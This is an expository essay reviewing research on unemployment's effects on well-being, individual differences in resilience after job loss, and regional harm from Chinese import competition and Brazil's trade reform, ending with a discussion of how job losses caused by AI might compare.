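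Jahoda later argued that employment provides a wage and five unintended benefits: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. Someone who loses a job loses all of these at once, and time alone doesn't replace them. The psychologist David Fryer thought instead that the main damage came from poverty, which stops people from planning their lives and acting on those plans.

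Both were partly right, according to an Australian study of unemployed people that Chan and colleagues cite. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low well-being, but status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. European research suggests that unemployed people often see their friends as much as before, and that they drop out of clubs and outings mainly because they can't afford them.

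The monthly German data fit poorly with Jahoda's account. If losing a shared purpose were central, people's sense of purpose should drop soon after the job ends, but Lawes and colleagues found no significant drop after mass layoffs. Perhaps the drop takes longer than a few months, or people with families and hobbies find purpose in those instead. Loss of status and money fits the evidence better, since both could make people think less well of their lives without making each day feel worse.

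The best evidence on status comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. Chan and colleagues describe a German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb of people who moved straight from unemployment into retirement. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age, though they received no significant increase in benefits and were no more socially active.

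The treadmill theory doesn't obviously explain this. These people's daily lives had barely improved, but they were now pensioners instead of unemployed. Chan and colleagues attribute the change to a social norm that adults of working age should work. Another possibility is that retirement ends the strain of applying for jobs and being turned down. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people who feel they ought to be working also feel they ought to keep applying.

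Other evidence also suggests that the norm of working makes unemployment more harmful. Across 29 studies, unemployment harmed well-being more in countries where people believed more strongly in a duty to work. In Britain, it hurt less when a person's partner, other adults in the household or many people of the same sex in the region were also out of work, even though jobs are harder to find where unemployment is high.

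The German finding is compatible with the gap that Clark and Lepinteur found among retirees. People can be happier in retirement than in their last year of unemployment and still be less happy than retirees who always had work.

### Whether choice matters more than having a job

Unemployment is hard to get used to, but most people cope well with retirement. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, about 70% of retirees showed little change in well-being when they stopped work, about 25% declined and then recovered, and about 5% improved. The study found no group with a lasting decline, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

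Chan and colleagues explain the contrast mainly by choice. Most retirees decide to stop working, but unemployed people by definition want a job. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced out, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who left willingly, even after researchers allow for earlier health, income and type of job. Similarly, in one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who worked for the money and would have preferred to be at home.

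These comparisons are the strongest support for the argument because they involve people with the same work status. But people who are unhappy in retirement may be more inclined to remember it as forced, so their unhappiness could be affecting whether they say they chose to retire.

Studies of lottery winners are less informative. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, even in a group whose prizes averaged $7.2 million in today's money. Many used the winnings to work fewer hours or take unpaid leave. This shows that most people want some work even when they don't need the pay, but it doesn't show that working made the winners happier than stopping would have.

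The Gulf states do not show how people fare without work either, because many of their citizens have government jobs. Most Gulf governments used to employ over 60% of their working citizens. Across Arab countries, public employees report more satisfaction with life than private ones, but they also usually have better pay, more security and a lighter workload. Their experience suggests that a job can support well-being even if the state created it. The risk is that people come to depend on an employer that may run short of money, as several Gulf governments did when oil prices fell in the 2010s.

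The unemployed Germans who felt better after becoming pensioners are evidence against the claim that choice matters most. They had not chosen to lose their jobs, and many became pensioners by reaching pension age rather than by deciding to retire. Choice clearly matters among people in the same position, but the evidence doesn't show that it matters more than money or social standing.

The same caution applies to what Chan and colleagues say about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They call purely financial measures valuable but far from enough, because money doesn't restore status or purpose. That seems right but incomplete. They left out studies of basic income itself, and financial strain was the strongest predictor of low well-being in the Australian study. With a basic income, Peter would probably still feel he ought to have a job, but he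 would no longer have to worry about the rent.

They also expect the norm to weaken if AI puts nearly everyone out of paid work, but to persist if AI displaces only some people. A claims clerk who loses her job while her neighbours keep theirs would then face much the same judgement as an unemployed person does today. An employer could spare some staff that judgement by asking for volunteers before dismissing anyone. A clerk of 63 with a good pension may be happier to leave than one of 45 with a mortgage. But an insurer that wants to close a whole department by the end of the month won't find enough volunteers.

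## How and why people differ in their psychological response to job loss

Life satisfaction falls on average when people become unemployed, but individual responses vary widely. *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2024) cites a German study by Gielen and van Ours in which about half of the people who became unemployed were less satisfied with their lives afterwards and a quarter were more satisfied. Some of those changes are just noise, because people's answers drift from year to year even when nothing has happened to them. But Lawes and colleagues used a model that separates out this noise and still found large differences between people on every measure of well-being they tried.

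These differences can cancel out in an average. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being* compares people who lost a job with similar people who did not, and reports no difference between the two groups in how life satisfaction changed from 2018 to 2019. It concludes that most people are highly resilient. But the average changes would also match if losing a job lowered life satisfaction by one point for half of the people and raised it by one point for the other half.

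To find out how many people are badly affected, psychologists try to group people with similar response trajectories, the paths their well-being takes before and after the event.

### Sorting people into classes

The usual method is growth mixture modelling. In its simplest form, it describes each person's path with a straight line:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢt + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person i in year t, aᵢ is that person's starting level, bᵢ is the slope, or change per year, and eᵢₜ is the difference between the person's actual score and the line. If Peter, the small-town claims clerk, starts at 7 and loses half a point a year, his a is 7 and his b is −0.5. To model a dip followed by a recovery, researchers fit a curve, or separate lines before and after the job loss.

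The model then supposes that the population consists of a few hidden classes, each with its own typical path. For someone in class k,

aᵢ = Aₖ + uᵢ and bᵢ = Bₖ + vᵢ

Aₖ and Bₖ are the average starting level and slope in the class, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the person's own departures from them. Nobody can observe the classes directly. A computer searches for the typical paths and class sizes that fit the survey answers best, then works out each person's chance of belonging to each class:

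P(class k, given i's answers) = πₖfₖ(yᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼfⱼ(yᵢ)

πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and fₖ(yᵢ) is how likely a member of that class would be to give person i's answers. Suppose 70% of people belong to a stable class and 30% to a declining one, and Peter's answers are four times as likely to come from a member of the declining class. His chance of belonging to it is (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%.

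Researchers have to choose the number of classes. They usually try two, three, four and more, but the statistical tests often give different answers, so researchers also consider which version makes most sense to them.

The analyst also has to decide how much people in the same class may differ. Setting vᵢ to zero gives everyone in a class the same slope. Another common restriction makes the spread of people around the typical path equal in every class, so a class of contented people with steady lives must be as varied as a class of people in trouble. These restrictions make the model easier to fit, and most studies of this kind have used them.

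These assumptions can also change how many people are counted as resilient. Suppose that of 100 displaced workers, 50 hardly change, 30 drop by about a point and recover, and 20 drop by three or four points. If every class must have the same spread, the best fit may be a class of 80 who changed little or moderately and a class of the 20 who dropped most. If the spread can differ, the model may instead find a tight class of 50 who hardly changed and a loose class of the other 50. A researcher who calls the steadier class resilient would report a resilience rate of 80% with the restriction and 50% without it, from the same data.

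### How many people are resilient

In *From Marianthal to Latent Growth Mixture Modeling*, Galatzer-Levy, Bonanno and Mancini (2010) used a German survey to study 774 people aged 21 to 60 who had become unemployed. They used three yearly interviews from before people lost their jobs, one from the year it happened and four from afterwards. They put 69% in a stable class, which they called resilient.

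Infurna and Luthar (2016), in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought*, analyzed a larger sample of 2,461 people from the same survey. They too found that the resilient class was the largest when they used the usual restrictions, which assume that every class has the same spread and that people in the same class change by the same amount. When they removed these restrictions, the resilience rate after unemployment fell from 81% to about 48%, according to *Natural Resilience to Major Life Stressors Not So Common*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study. Infurna warned that sweeping claims about resilience encourage people to blame those who don't recover and to conclude that nobody needs help.

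In *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away*, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016) replied that this was not a true replication. Infurna and Luthar had used different years, different people and more interviews from before the event, and they found three classes where the original study had found four. Infurna and Luthar had also said that the original study fixed the slope, but it had not done so for job loss. The objection has some force, but it also shows how easily the estimated resilience rate changes, since it had moved from 69% to 81% before anyone relaxed a model restriction.

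They also objected that entropy, a score from 0 to 1 for how confidently a model sorts people into classes, fell from 0.77 in the original model to 0.62 in the new one. They argued that the largest class had become a catch-all whose members differed so much that their average path barely moved. In the original studies, the paths of different classes diverged by as much as five points around the event, while in the new analysis no path shifted by more than one.

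High entropy is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that treats everyone in a class as alike can sort people confidently even when those in a class differ. The better argument is that Infurna and Luthar found so much overlap between their two classes that they doubted whether the classes were distinct. That overlap weakens the 48% figure but does not support the 69% figure.

Many studies have found rates similar to the higher one. *Resilience to potential trauma and adversity through regulatory flexibility* (Bonanno, Chen and Galatzer-Levy, 2023) reports that the resilient class averaged 66% across 63 analyses of many kinds of adversity, and that the type of model didn't explain why rates differed between studies. But agreement among studies that assume the same spread in every class doesn't show that the assumption is sound. In the few studies that let the spread differ between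 classes, the stable class tends to be among the smallest.

People may not fall into distinct classes at all. Doré and Bolger, in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, fitted a separate curve to each of 1,800 people drawn at random from the same 2,461, without sorting them into classes. If resilient people were a distinct group, a chart of everyone's slopes should have more than one hump, as a chart of heights would for a room of adults and toddlers. They found a single hump with longer tails than a bell curve, meaning that unusually many people improved or declined dramatically. Some people's paths looked nothing like the average or went in the opposite direction.

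This result isn't conclusive, because the model pulls each person's curve towards the average, which could blur two nearby peaks in the distribution into one. The slopes also cover all of a person's years in the survey, about 17 on average, not just those around the job loss. Doré and Bolger accept that classes might exist, or be useful as labels. But a continuum would explain why the two camps got such different rates of resilience from the same survey. If people vary smoothly, the share who count as resilient depends on where researchers set the cutoff, just as the share who count as tall depends on the cutoff height.

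Doré and Bolger also measured how much of the variation in reported satisfaction each part of their model explained. A single curve for everyone, based only on years before or after unemployment, explained less than 3%. Allowing each person their own overall level of satisfaction raised this to 44%, and allowing each person a separate curve raised it to 58%. So people differ from one another in general satisfaction much more than the typical person's satisfaction changes around unemployment.

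A cheerful person can lose as much satisfaction after a layoff as a gloomy one and still be more satisfied. A researcher who met them only afterward would probably call the cheerful one resilient. Temperament could therefore explain much of how satisfied unemployed people are but little of how much unemployment lowers their satisfaction.

### Depression and the return to work

How people feel after losing a job could also affect how soon they work again. In *Emergence of depression following job loss prospectively predicts lower rates of reemployment*, Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno applied growth mixture modelling to survey answers from 500 Americans who had lost a job between 1996 and 2006. The participants, whose average age was in the late fifties, came from a long-running survey of older adults that asked every two years which of eight symptoms of depression they had had in the past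 week. The answers covered the period from two years before the job loss to four years after it.

| Symptoms of depression | Share of people | Employed after 2 years | Employed after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few throughout ("resilient") | 72% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Rising after the job loss | 10% | 53.7% | 33.3% |
| Many before and after | 9% | 45.7% | 40.0% |
| Many before, then fewer | 9% | 62.5% | 58.3% |

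Nearly half of those who were depressed after losing their jobs had been depressed before. Even the 10% may overstate the harm, because some people in their late fifties become depressed while still in work, and the study had no comparison group of people who had kept their jobs. The 72% comes from a model in which everyone in a class has the same slope, so the same doubts apply to it as to the German figures.

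Stolove and colleagues conclude that new depression kept people out of work, not the other way round. They argue that if being out of work had caused the depression, the newly depressed group should already have been less likely to be working than the resilient group after two years. The gap was not statistically significant at two years but was large at four.

This argument has several problems. The newly depressed group contained only about 50 people. They were in fact less likely than the resilient group to be working after two years, and the margin of error is wide enough that their odds of being without a job could have been two and a half times as high.

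The researchers also used the symptoms people reported in the fourth year to assign them to groups. A woman who found a job within a year, lost it in the third year and then became depressed would probably be placed in the newly depressed group. Her case would appear to support the claim that depression keeps people out of work, even though she lost her job before she became depressed.

Slow re-employment can't be the main explanation for the gap either. Employment in the newly depressed group fell from about 54% in the second year to 33% in the fourth, so at least roughly a fifth of the group must have gone back to work and then been without a job again.

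One reason may be that many of them were in their sixties by the fourth year and could claim a pension. The employment figures don't separate people who wanted a job from people who had retired. Illness could have caused both the depression and the retirement. The newly depressed group was in worse health than the resilient group from the start, and the employment comparison adjusted for age, sex and education but not for health.

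The study identifies a small group of older workers who are at high risk of not working four years after losing a job. It doesn't show that treating their depression would get them back to work, and it is a poor guide to what would happen to a 35-year-old clerk who lost a job.

### Personality and a sense of control

If temperament explains who suffers most, traits measured before a job loss should predict how far well-being falls after it. Psychologists have mostly tested the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Their results, which Lawes and colleagues review, are inconsistent.

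In German data, Boyce and colleagues found that life satisfaction fell further after job loss among conscientious people, who tend to be organized and hard-working. This is plausible, since people who take pride in working hard may find it harder to be without work. Hahn and colleagues found the same, and also that introverts fared worse. In British data, however, Yap, Anusic and Lucas found that agreeableness was the trait that mattered, and that agreeable people lost less satisfaction. In Australia, Anusic and colleagues found that none of the traits they examined changed the effect of becoming unemployed on life satisfaction or mood.

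The two studies that agree about conscientiousness both used German panel data, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. Chance could also produce a pattern like this. If a researcher tests five unrelated traits and none of them matters, the probability that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

Nearly one such study in four would therefore find a trait that seems to protect people, and different studies would find different ones.

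Unemployment can also change personality. *Personality change following unemployment* compares people who stayed in work with people who lost their jobs, and reports significant changes in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness among those who were still unemployed. People who had found work again changed little. If someone scores low on conscientiousness after a year of rejections, the rejections may be the reason, so a study has to measure personality before the job loss to learn how personality affects people's response to it.

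Locus of control, the extent to which people believe that their own actions rather than luck or other people determine what happens to them, may also matter. Its effect isn't obvious, because someone with a strong sense of control may search harder for a job but may also feel more responsible for not finding one. Lawes and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Infurna and others in which people's sense of control before unemployment made no difference to how far their life satisfaction fell.

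In a study by Winkelmann, an active social life gave no protection either, though some research suggests that religious people suffer less. Whom people blame also seems to matter. Those who blame their own failings for the job loss tend to be less satisfied with their lives than those who blame the economy. But some of that difference may reflect how they lost their jobs. A clerk whose whole office closed has good reason to blame the economy, whereas one the insurer singled out for dismissal may be less sure.

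Lawes and colleagues ran the most thorough test of inner resources. They used the same monthly app survey of German jobseekers as in their earlier study of mood and meaning, which had collected more than 23,000 observations from 1,540 people. After dropping incomplete records, they analyzed up to 399 people who had registered as jobseekers because of a mass layoff or closure, and up to 744 who had registered for other reasons, such as a contract about to end.

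While they were still employed, participants answered questions about six fairly stable traits: autonomy, personal growth, good relations with others, purpose in life, self-acceptance and "environmental mastery", which is the ability to find or create surroundings that suit one's needs. The researchers expected people who scored high on these to cope better. In simplified form, they estimated

Δᵢ = α + β × traitᵢ + γ × starting levelᵢ + residualᵢ

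where Δᵢ is the difference between person i's well-being in months of unemployment and in months of work. The starting level is the person's well-being before unemployment. All scores run from 0 to 100. If β is 0.1, someone who scores ten points higher on the trait does one point better when unemployed, and if β is zero the trait gives no protection.

They estimated β 468 times, once for each combination of the six traits, 13 measures of well-being, two groups of jobseekers and three sets of circumstances. After they corrected for the number of tests, only ten estimates differed significantly from zero, and none of those were for people affected by mass layoffs.

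Eight of them linked environmental mastery to mood, not to satisfaction with life. They appeared mostly among people who thought they were unlikely to find a job soon. Even there the effect was modest. Someone who scored 20 points higher on environmental mastery would be about three to four points better off in mood. This may be a real benefit, since people who are good at organizing their lives could fill empty days with things they enjoy, but it wouldn't change how they judge a life without a job.

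So many null results are hard to dismiss, but they don't prove that temperament is irrelevant. The large differences between people remain unexplained, and an unmeasured trait could account for some of them. The survey also took place during a boom, when most participants soon found work. Inner resources may matter more after two years of looking for a job.

### Money and the prospect of a new job

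Evidence on people's circumstances is more consistent. Research by Luo and others, cited by Lawes and colleagues, found that savings or another source of income strongly protected people's well-being during unemployment. Several studies also find that unemployment lowers life satisfaction more in countries with less generous benefits. This fits the Australian finding on financial strain.

Stolove and colleagues found that education and health predicted which path a person's depression would follow, but income and debt did not. But the newly depressed group had only about 50 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect of money. McGiffin, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2019) used the same method on 3,204 older adults who had become disabled, and found that both education and financial assets predicted who would have few symptoms throughout. Disability differs from job loss, but it can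 also reduce a person's income.

How much unemployment lowers life satisfaction seems to depend heavily on whether people expect to find work. In each month of unemployment, Lawes and colleagues asked people how likely they were to start a paid job within three months. They counted answers of 60% or more as good prospects and 50% or less as poor ones. In the mass-layoff group, life satisfaction was 6.0 to 7.3 points lower in unemployed months with poor prospects than in months of work, but only 3.2 to 3.9 points lower in unemployed months with good prospects. The ranges cover results from three survey questions, and the gap between good and poor prospects was statistically significant for two of them.

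People with good job prospects even gained in some ways. Their satisfaction with leisure was 7.5 points higher than when they had been working, and they scored 3.8 points higher on one of two questions about happiness. People with poor prospects had just as much free time but, on average, got neither benefit. Satisfaction with income fell sharply in both groups, so expecting a salary soon didn't make people any happier with their current income.

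This may explain why some people feel better after losing a job. Once Joan had an offer, she could treat the rest of her three weeks out of work as a holiday. Peter had the same free mornings, but no job to look forward to.

The direction of cause and effect isn't certain, because unhappiness could make people pessimistic as well as the reverse. People who have been searching for a long time have more reason for pessimism, and they may also be unhappy about other things that have gone wrong in the meantime. The study's comparison of expectations with the six traits also favors expectations, because participants reported them in the same months as their well-being, while the researchers used only the first measurement of each trait.

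Expectations depend on more than circumstances. Two clerks in the same town, with the same experience and the same vacancies to apply for, may judge their chances quite differently. Some of the effect that Lawes and colleagues attribute to the situation could come from optimism, which is part of temperament.

A weak local job market leaves people with little hope of finding work, but the British evidence on regional unemployment suggests it may also spare them some of the stigma.

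Even with these reservations, money and job prospects have explained who suffers better than any trait has. The evidence so far suggests that people with different personalities seem to lose similar amounts of life satisfaction when they lose a job, while the same person may feel quite different from one month to the next, depending on whether a new job is in sight.

### Predicting who will struggle

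Bonanno and colleagues describe a "resilience paradox" in which researchers can predict fairly well what proportion of people will cope with a bad event, but not which people. Many things are associated with coping well, including income, social support, personality and past stress. But the correlations are usually below 0.30, and several predictors together typically explain only 1% to 6% of the variation in outcomes. Most of this research concerns injuries, disasters and illness, although the job-loss studies seem to fit the pattern. An employer about to close a department may therefore not be able to tell in advance which staff will need help.

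A rough calculation shows what such figures mean in practice. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs and 100 of them will become depressed. A questionnaire flags the 200 who seem most at risk, and the correlation between being flagged and becoming depressed is 0.2, equivalent to 4% of the variation. The share of all 1,000 people who are both flagged and later depressed is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.044

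Of the 200 people the questionnaire flags, 44 would become depressed, compared with 20 if an employer picked 200 names at random. The questionnaire also misses 56 people who would become depressed, and 156 of those it flags would not. A flagged worker is about three times as likely to become depressed as an unflagged one, which is useful to a support programme with 200 places. But telling a flagged worker that she will become depressed would be wrong nearly four times in five.

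Bonanno and colleagues found no evidence that questionnaires designed to measure a resilient personality predict who will stay well after adversity, although people with high scores do report good mental health when they answer. In one experiment, high scorers said a stressful task hadn't upset them much, but their bodies and behaviour showed as much strain as everyone else's.

Traits may predict so little partly because the same trait can help in one situation and hurt in another. A conscientious person might send ten job applications a week but also find each rejection more painful. Averaged over a whole period of unemployment, the benefits and harms would partly cancel out. Machine-learning models that combine many kinds of information have improved predictions of who will be resilient, but they haven't yet shown how resilient people cope.

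An employer's personnel files can help it predict how workers will fare after a layoff. In Sweden, age, schooling and location were enough to identify many of the workers who would lose the most earnings after a closure. These facts also give some indication of how soon a person can expect another job. They don't show who has savings or a history of depression, or what will happen after the layoff.

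That last gap is serious because some of the most useful information doesn't exist on the day of dismissal. Peter couldn't have known then that he would still be looking for work a year later. The Americans who became depressed after losing their jobs averaged about 1.3 symptoms out of eight at the start of the study, compared with 0.7 in the resilient group. A screening test before the layoff would have missed most of them, and finding them would have required asking again in the following years.

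## What happened to people in regions hit by import competition

Peter, the claims clerk, lost his job in a small town whose other employers carried on much as before. If the town's largest factory had closed instead, finding another job and moving away would both have become harder for everyone. People without wages spend less, so cafés and builders stop hiring just as hundreds of people start applying to them. House prices fall, and a family that sells its home may not raise enough for a deposit elsewhere. The friends who might have told Peter about a vacancy are looking for work themselves. The town also collects less tax. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that competition from Chinese imports reduced local tax revenue and public services in the American areas it hit hardest, and left more children in poverty.

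The rise in American imports from China is the best-studied case of an economic shock to whole regions. These imports grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, measured in 2007 prices, with most of the growth around and after China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the harm thinly.

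### Measuring a town's exposure

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They calculated how exposed each one was with this formula:

exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

ΔMⱼ is the growth in national imports from China of the goods that industry j makes. Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in area i who work in that industry, Lⱼ is the number who work in it nationwide, and Lᵢ is the total number of workers in the area. For each industry, the formula assigns the area a share of the import growth equal to its share of the industry's jobs, then divides by the total number of local workers. It then adds up the results across industries.

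Two hypothetical towns have 10,000 workers each, 2,000 of them in factories. One makes furniture and the other processes food. Nationally, the furniture industry employs 400,000 people, and Chinese furniture imports grow by $2.1 billion. Food processing employs 500,000, and Chinese imports of processed food grow by $125 million.

furniture town: (2,000 / 400,000) × ($2.1 billion / 10,000) = $1,050 per worker

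food town: (2,000 / 500,000) × ($125 million / 10,000) = $50 per worker

Two towns can have equally large manufacturing sectors even though one is far more exposed to import competition. Real areas differed in a similar way. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure grew by about $1,000 more per worker in an area at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories too. To isolate the import growth caused by changes in China, the three economists used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict each area's exposure.

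### Fewer jobs, and not only in factories

For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by 0.60 percentage points. Employment outside manufacturing did not make up for the loss. It fell by a further 0.18 points, though that drop could be due to chance. About a quarter of the people who lost work became unemployed, and the rest did not look for another job. If each of the two towns has 14,000 working-age adults, the furniture town would have about 108 fewer people in work than the food town.

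The harm spread beyond factory workers. Among people with no college education, employment outside manufacturing fell by 0.53 points, nearly as much as employment within it. Wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8%, probably because shops and services had fewer customers and more job applicants. Average manufacturing wages did not fall, perhaps because factories kept their most productive workers.

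Household earnings fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while government benefits rose by $58 per resident. Although these figures cover different groups, benefits clearly replaced only a small part of the loss. The estimates imply that roughly one in ten people who lost work went onto federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Disability payments rose over thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lose jobs to foreign competition.

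Autor and colleagues found no clear change in the number of working-age people living in exposed areas, although their estimates were imprecise. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), the same three economists found that employment and income per person were still lower in more exposed areas in 2019, even though the shock had levelled off around 2010.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

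Area averages can't show whether the people living in a town in 2019 are the ones who lost their jobs there in 2003. *Places versus people* links pay records from 43 states to census data and follows individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table compares an area one standard deviation more exposed than average with an average one. Job figures are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

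| Change since 2000 (percentage points) | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults employed | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, exposed areas had gained more jobs than other areas, yet a smaller share of their adults seemed to be working. This is because their working-age population had grown by about 5% more. If 60 out of 100 adults had jobs in 2000, adding 2.1 jobs and 5 adults would leave 62.1 out of 105 employed, or 59%. The gap in the employment rate was no longer statistically significant by 2019, so it may have closed. The fall in manufacturing jobs, about one in seven, is more certain.

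Factory workers in exposed areas mostly stayed where they were. By 2019, of every 1,000 people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 and were still of working age, 16 fewer than expected had taken a job in another area, 12 fewer were still in manufacturing locally, and 25 more had moved into other kinds of work nearby. These numbers are small partly because they cover all factory workers, including the many who never lost a job.

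The employment rate of these workers had nearly caught up by 2019, but many had worse jobs. Those who started with low or mid-level pay became less likely to reach the top third of earners. This was true even of middle earners who stayed in manufacturing. Workers who started in the top third lost ground for a decade and then regained nearly all of it.

White workers became less likely to leave exposed areas, while Black, Hispanic and other workers, taken together, became more likely to leave. Autor and colleagues offer several possible reasons why fewer people moved away overall. Moving costs money and separates people from family and friends. Cheaper housing and government benefits make it easier to stay. The other places where a furniture worker might look for a job may have lost factories too. They can't tell from their data which reason matters most.

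Former factory workers moving into other local work accounted for only 6% of the growth in non-manufacturing employment. Most of the growth came from people who were under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job. Women accounted for about three quarters of the net gain in employment. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, with most of the rest in shops, restaurants and hotels. After subtracting the lost factory jobs, 62% of the net gain was in the lowest third of the pay scale and 6% in the highest.

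Retirement may explain part of this. Older workers who had stayed began to draw public pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65, and that money paid for nurses and care staff in the area. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

As with the telephone operators, local employment recovered, but most of the people who had borne the losses did not share in the recovery. Aid aimed at these areas would therefore also have reached many newcomers.

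### Brazil's losses grew for twenty years

Chinese competition increased year after year, so it is hard to separate slow recovery from new harm. This is easier in Brazil, where the government cut the average tariff from 30.5% to 12.8% between 1990 and 1995, then left tariffs fairly stable. Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming and mining lost little, so the effect on a region depended on what it produced.

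*Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2014) follows workers for two decades after Brazil's trade reform began. Those who started in harder-hit regions fell further and further behind in formal employment and earnings. The published version, *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), reports that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10.

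Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute this partly to the slow movement of capital. A factory owner who loses tariff protection keeps his machines at first but stops replacing them, and over the years he or his competitors invest elsewhere. The region therefore offers less work each year, even without a new shock. Too few people left to offset this. Many were out of work for years and eventually found informal jobs, which lack legal protection and often pay less.

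The growing earnings gap covers only formal jobs, so it doesn't measure everything these regions lost or regained. Even so, the study is strong evidence against assuming that a region's losses will fade over time.

### Distress among people who kept their jobs

In *Globalization and Mental Distress*, Colantone, Crinò and Ogliari followed British workers in more than 100 industries from 1995 to 2007. They measured mental health with the same kind of 12-question scale on which British men had shown little adaptation to unemployment, and compared how each person's score changed as imports in their industry grew.

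Distress rose with imports. The researchers estimate that a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of import exposure would need £270 a year more in compensation than one in an industry at the 25th percentile. This estimate is rough because converting distress into money depends on a separate index of health and quality of life. The effect was largest among people who were already the most distressed. It was also stronger for workers who were young, short of money, supporting a large family or on a temporary contract, which fits the evidence that finances affect how people cope with job loss.

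Some of the harm came through lost jobs, but people who stayed in work were affected too. Their wages grew more slowly, they were less satisfied with their jobs, and they became gloomier about the future. Women were more distressed when their partner's industry faced more imports, and children had lower self-esteem and life satisfaction when their father's industry did.

Colantone and colleagues controlled for everything that affected a local labour market as a whole in a given year, so their estimates include the effect of working in an exposed industry but not the effect of living among people who did. For example, they would leave out the effect on a hairdresser who lost her customers when the town's factory closed.

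### Gains elsewhere and doubts about the method

Chinese imports also made goods cheaper for everyone, but comparing towns can't reveal a benefit they share. If cheaper goods raise living standards by 2% everywhere, and incomes fall by 3% in the furniture town but hold steady in another, researchers will find a 3% gap between the two. But the furniture town is only about 1% worse off than before, and the other is 2% better off. *You Autor Know*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, focuses on this limitation. It argues that readers have mistaken findings about how some areas fared relative to others for the overall effect of trade with China.

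The objection is right about what the method measures, but it does not refute the local losses. In their 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues added generous estimates of the gains to consumers and still found that average real income had fallen in a substantial fraction of areas. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that the paper does not dispute that free trade raises national output.

Exporters gained as well, but in 2007 the United States sold China only $57 billion of goods. Subtracting exports from imports in the 2013 study reduced the estimated effect of each $1,000 on manufacturing employment from 0.60 points to 0.45. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as it grew, lost fewer manufacturing jobs. Exposed American areas later gained service jobs too, but most arrived a decade late and went to people other than the displaced workers.

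Autor and colleagues also checked whether these areas were already declining. They found no consistent link between an area's exposure to Chinese imports after 1990 and its loss of manufacturing jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. They could not rule out that automation had weakened some industries and made them more vulnerable to imports. But when they accounted for how many local jobs consisted of routine tasks, which are the easiest to computerize, the estimated effect of imports hardly changed.

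The job rebound reported in 2025 is less certain. Adjusting for population trends from before 1990 reduced the estimated extra growth in working-age population from about 5% to 3%, so some of the new jobs may be due more to demographics than to trade.

National totals are even less certain, because they assume that differences between areas add up to a loss for the whole country. The 2013 study attributed 44% of the fall in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports, or 21% counting only import growth caused by changes within China. The 2021 paper attributed 55% of the fall between 2000 and 2019 to Chinese imports. In a published comment on that paper, Bertrand (2021) discussed how much of the national decline the shock could explain, but added that this question did not weaken the evidence on badly hit communities.

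### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of this should also apply if AI eliminates many jobs in one town. If an insurer closed its claims department, nearby cafés would lose lunchtime customers, just as they would if a factory closed. A later recovery in the number of jobs wouldn't show that the clerks who were laid off had recovered.

Unlike a factory that loses sales to imports, however, an insurer that automates its claims processing keeps its customers. Some of the money it saves stays in town if it cuts premiums or hires other staff locally, but local businesses such as cafés don't benefit if the savings go to shareholders elsewhere.

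In the British study, computerization and automation also had no statistically significant effect on workers' distress. This result is mildly reassuring, but it concerns older technology and a period when British unemployment fell from 8.7% to 5.3%.

Geography may be the biggest difference between import competition and AI. Furniture factories cluster in certain places, whereas every large city has people who process claims, keep accounts and write reports. A shock spread across many cities should do less damage to any one of them, and cities offer more kinds of work than factory towns do. Graduates, who do much of this work, also tend to be more willing than other workers to move for a job.

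A furniture worker who lost a job to Chinese imports could have moved to Orlando or Washington, which were among the large areas least exposed to them. But a claims clerk who loses her job to AI software and moves may find that insurers in the next city use the same software, and that it does much of the work in the accounts and customer-service departments where she might otherwise have applied. Studies of the China shock compared more and less exposed areas, a method that could miss much of the harm from AI. If AI eliminated the same share of office jobs in every city, a comparison between cities would show no effect.

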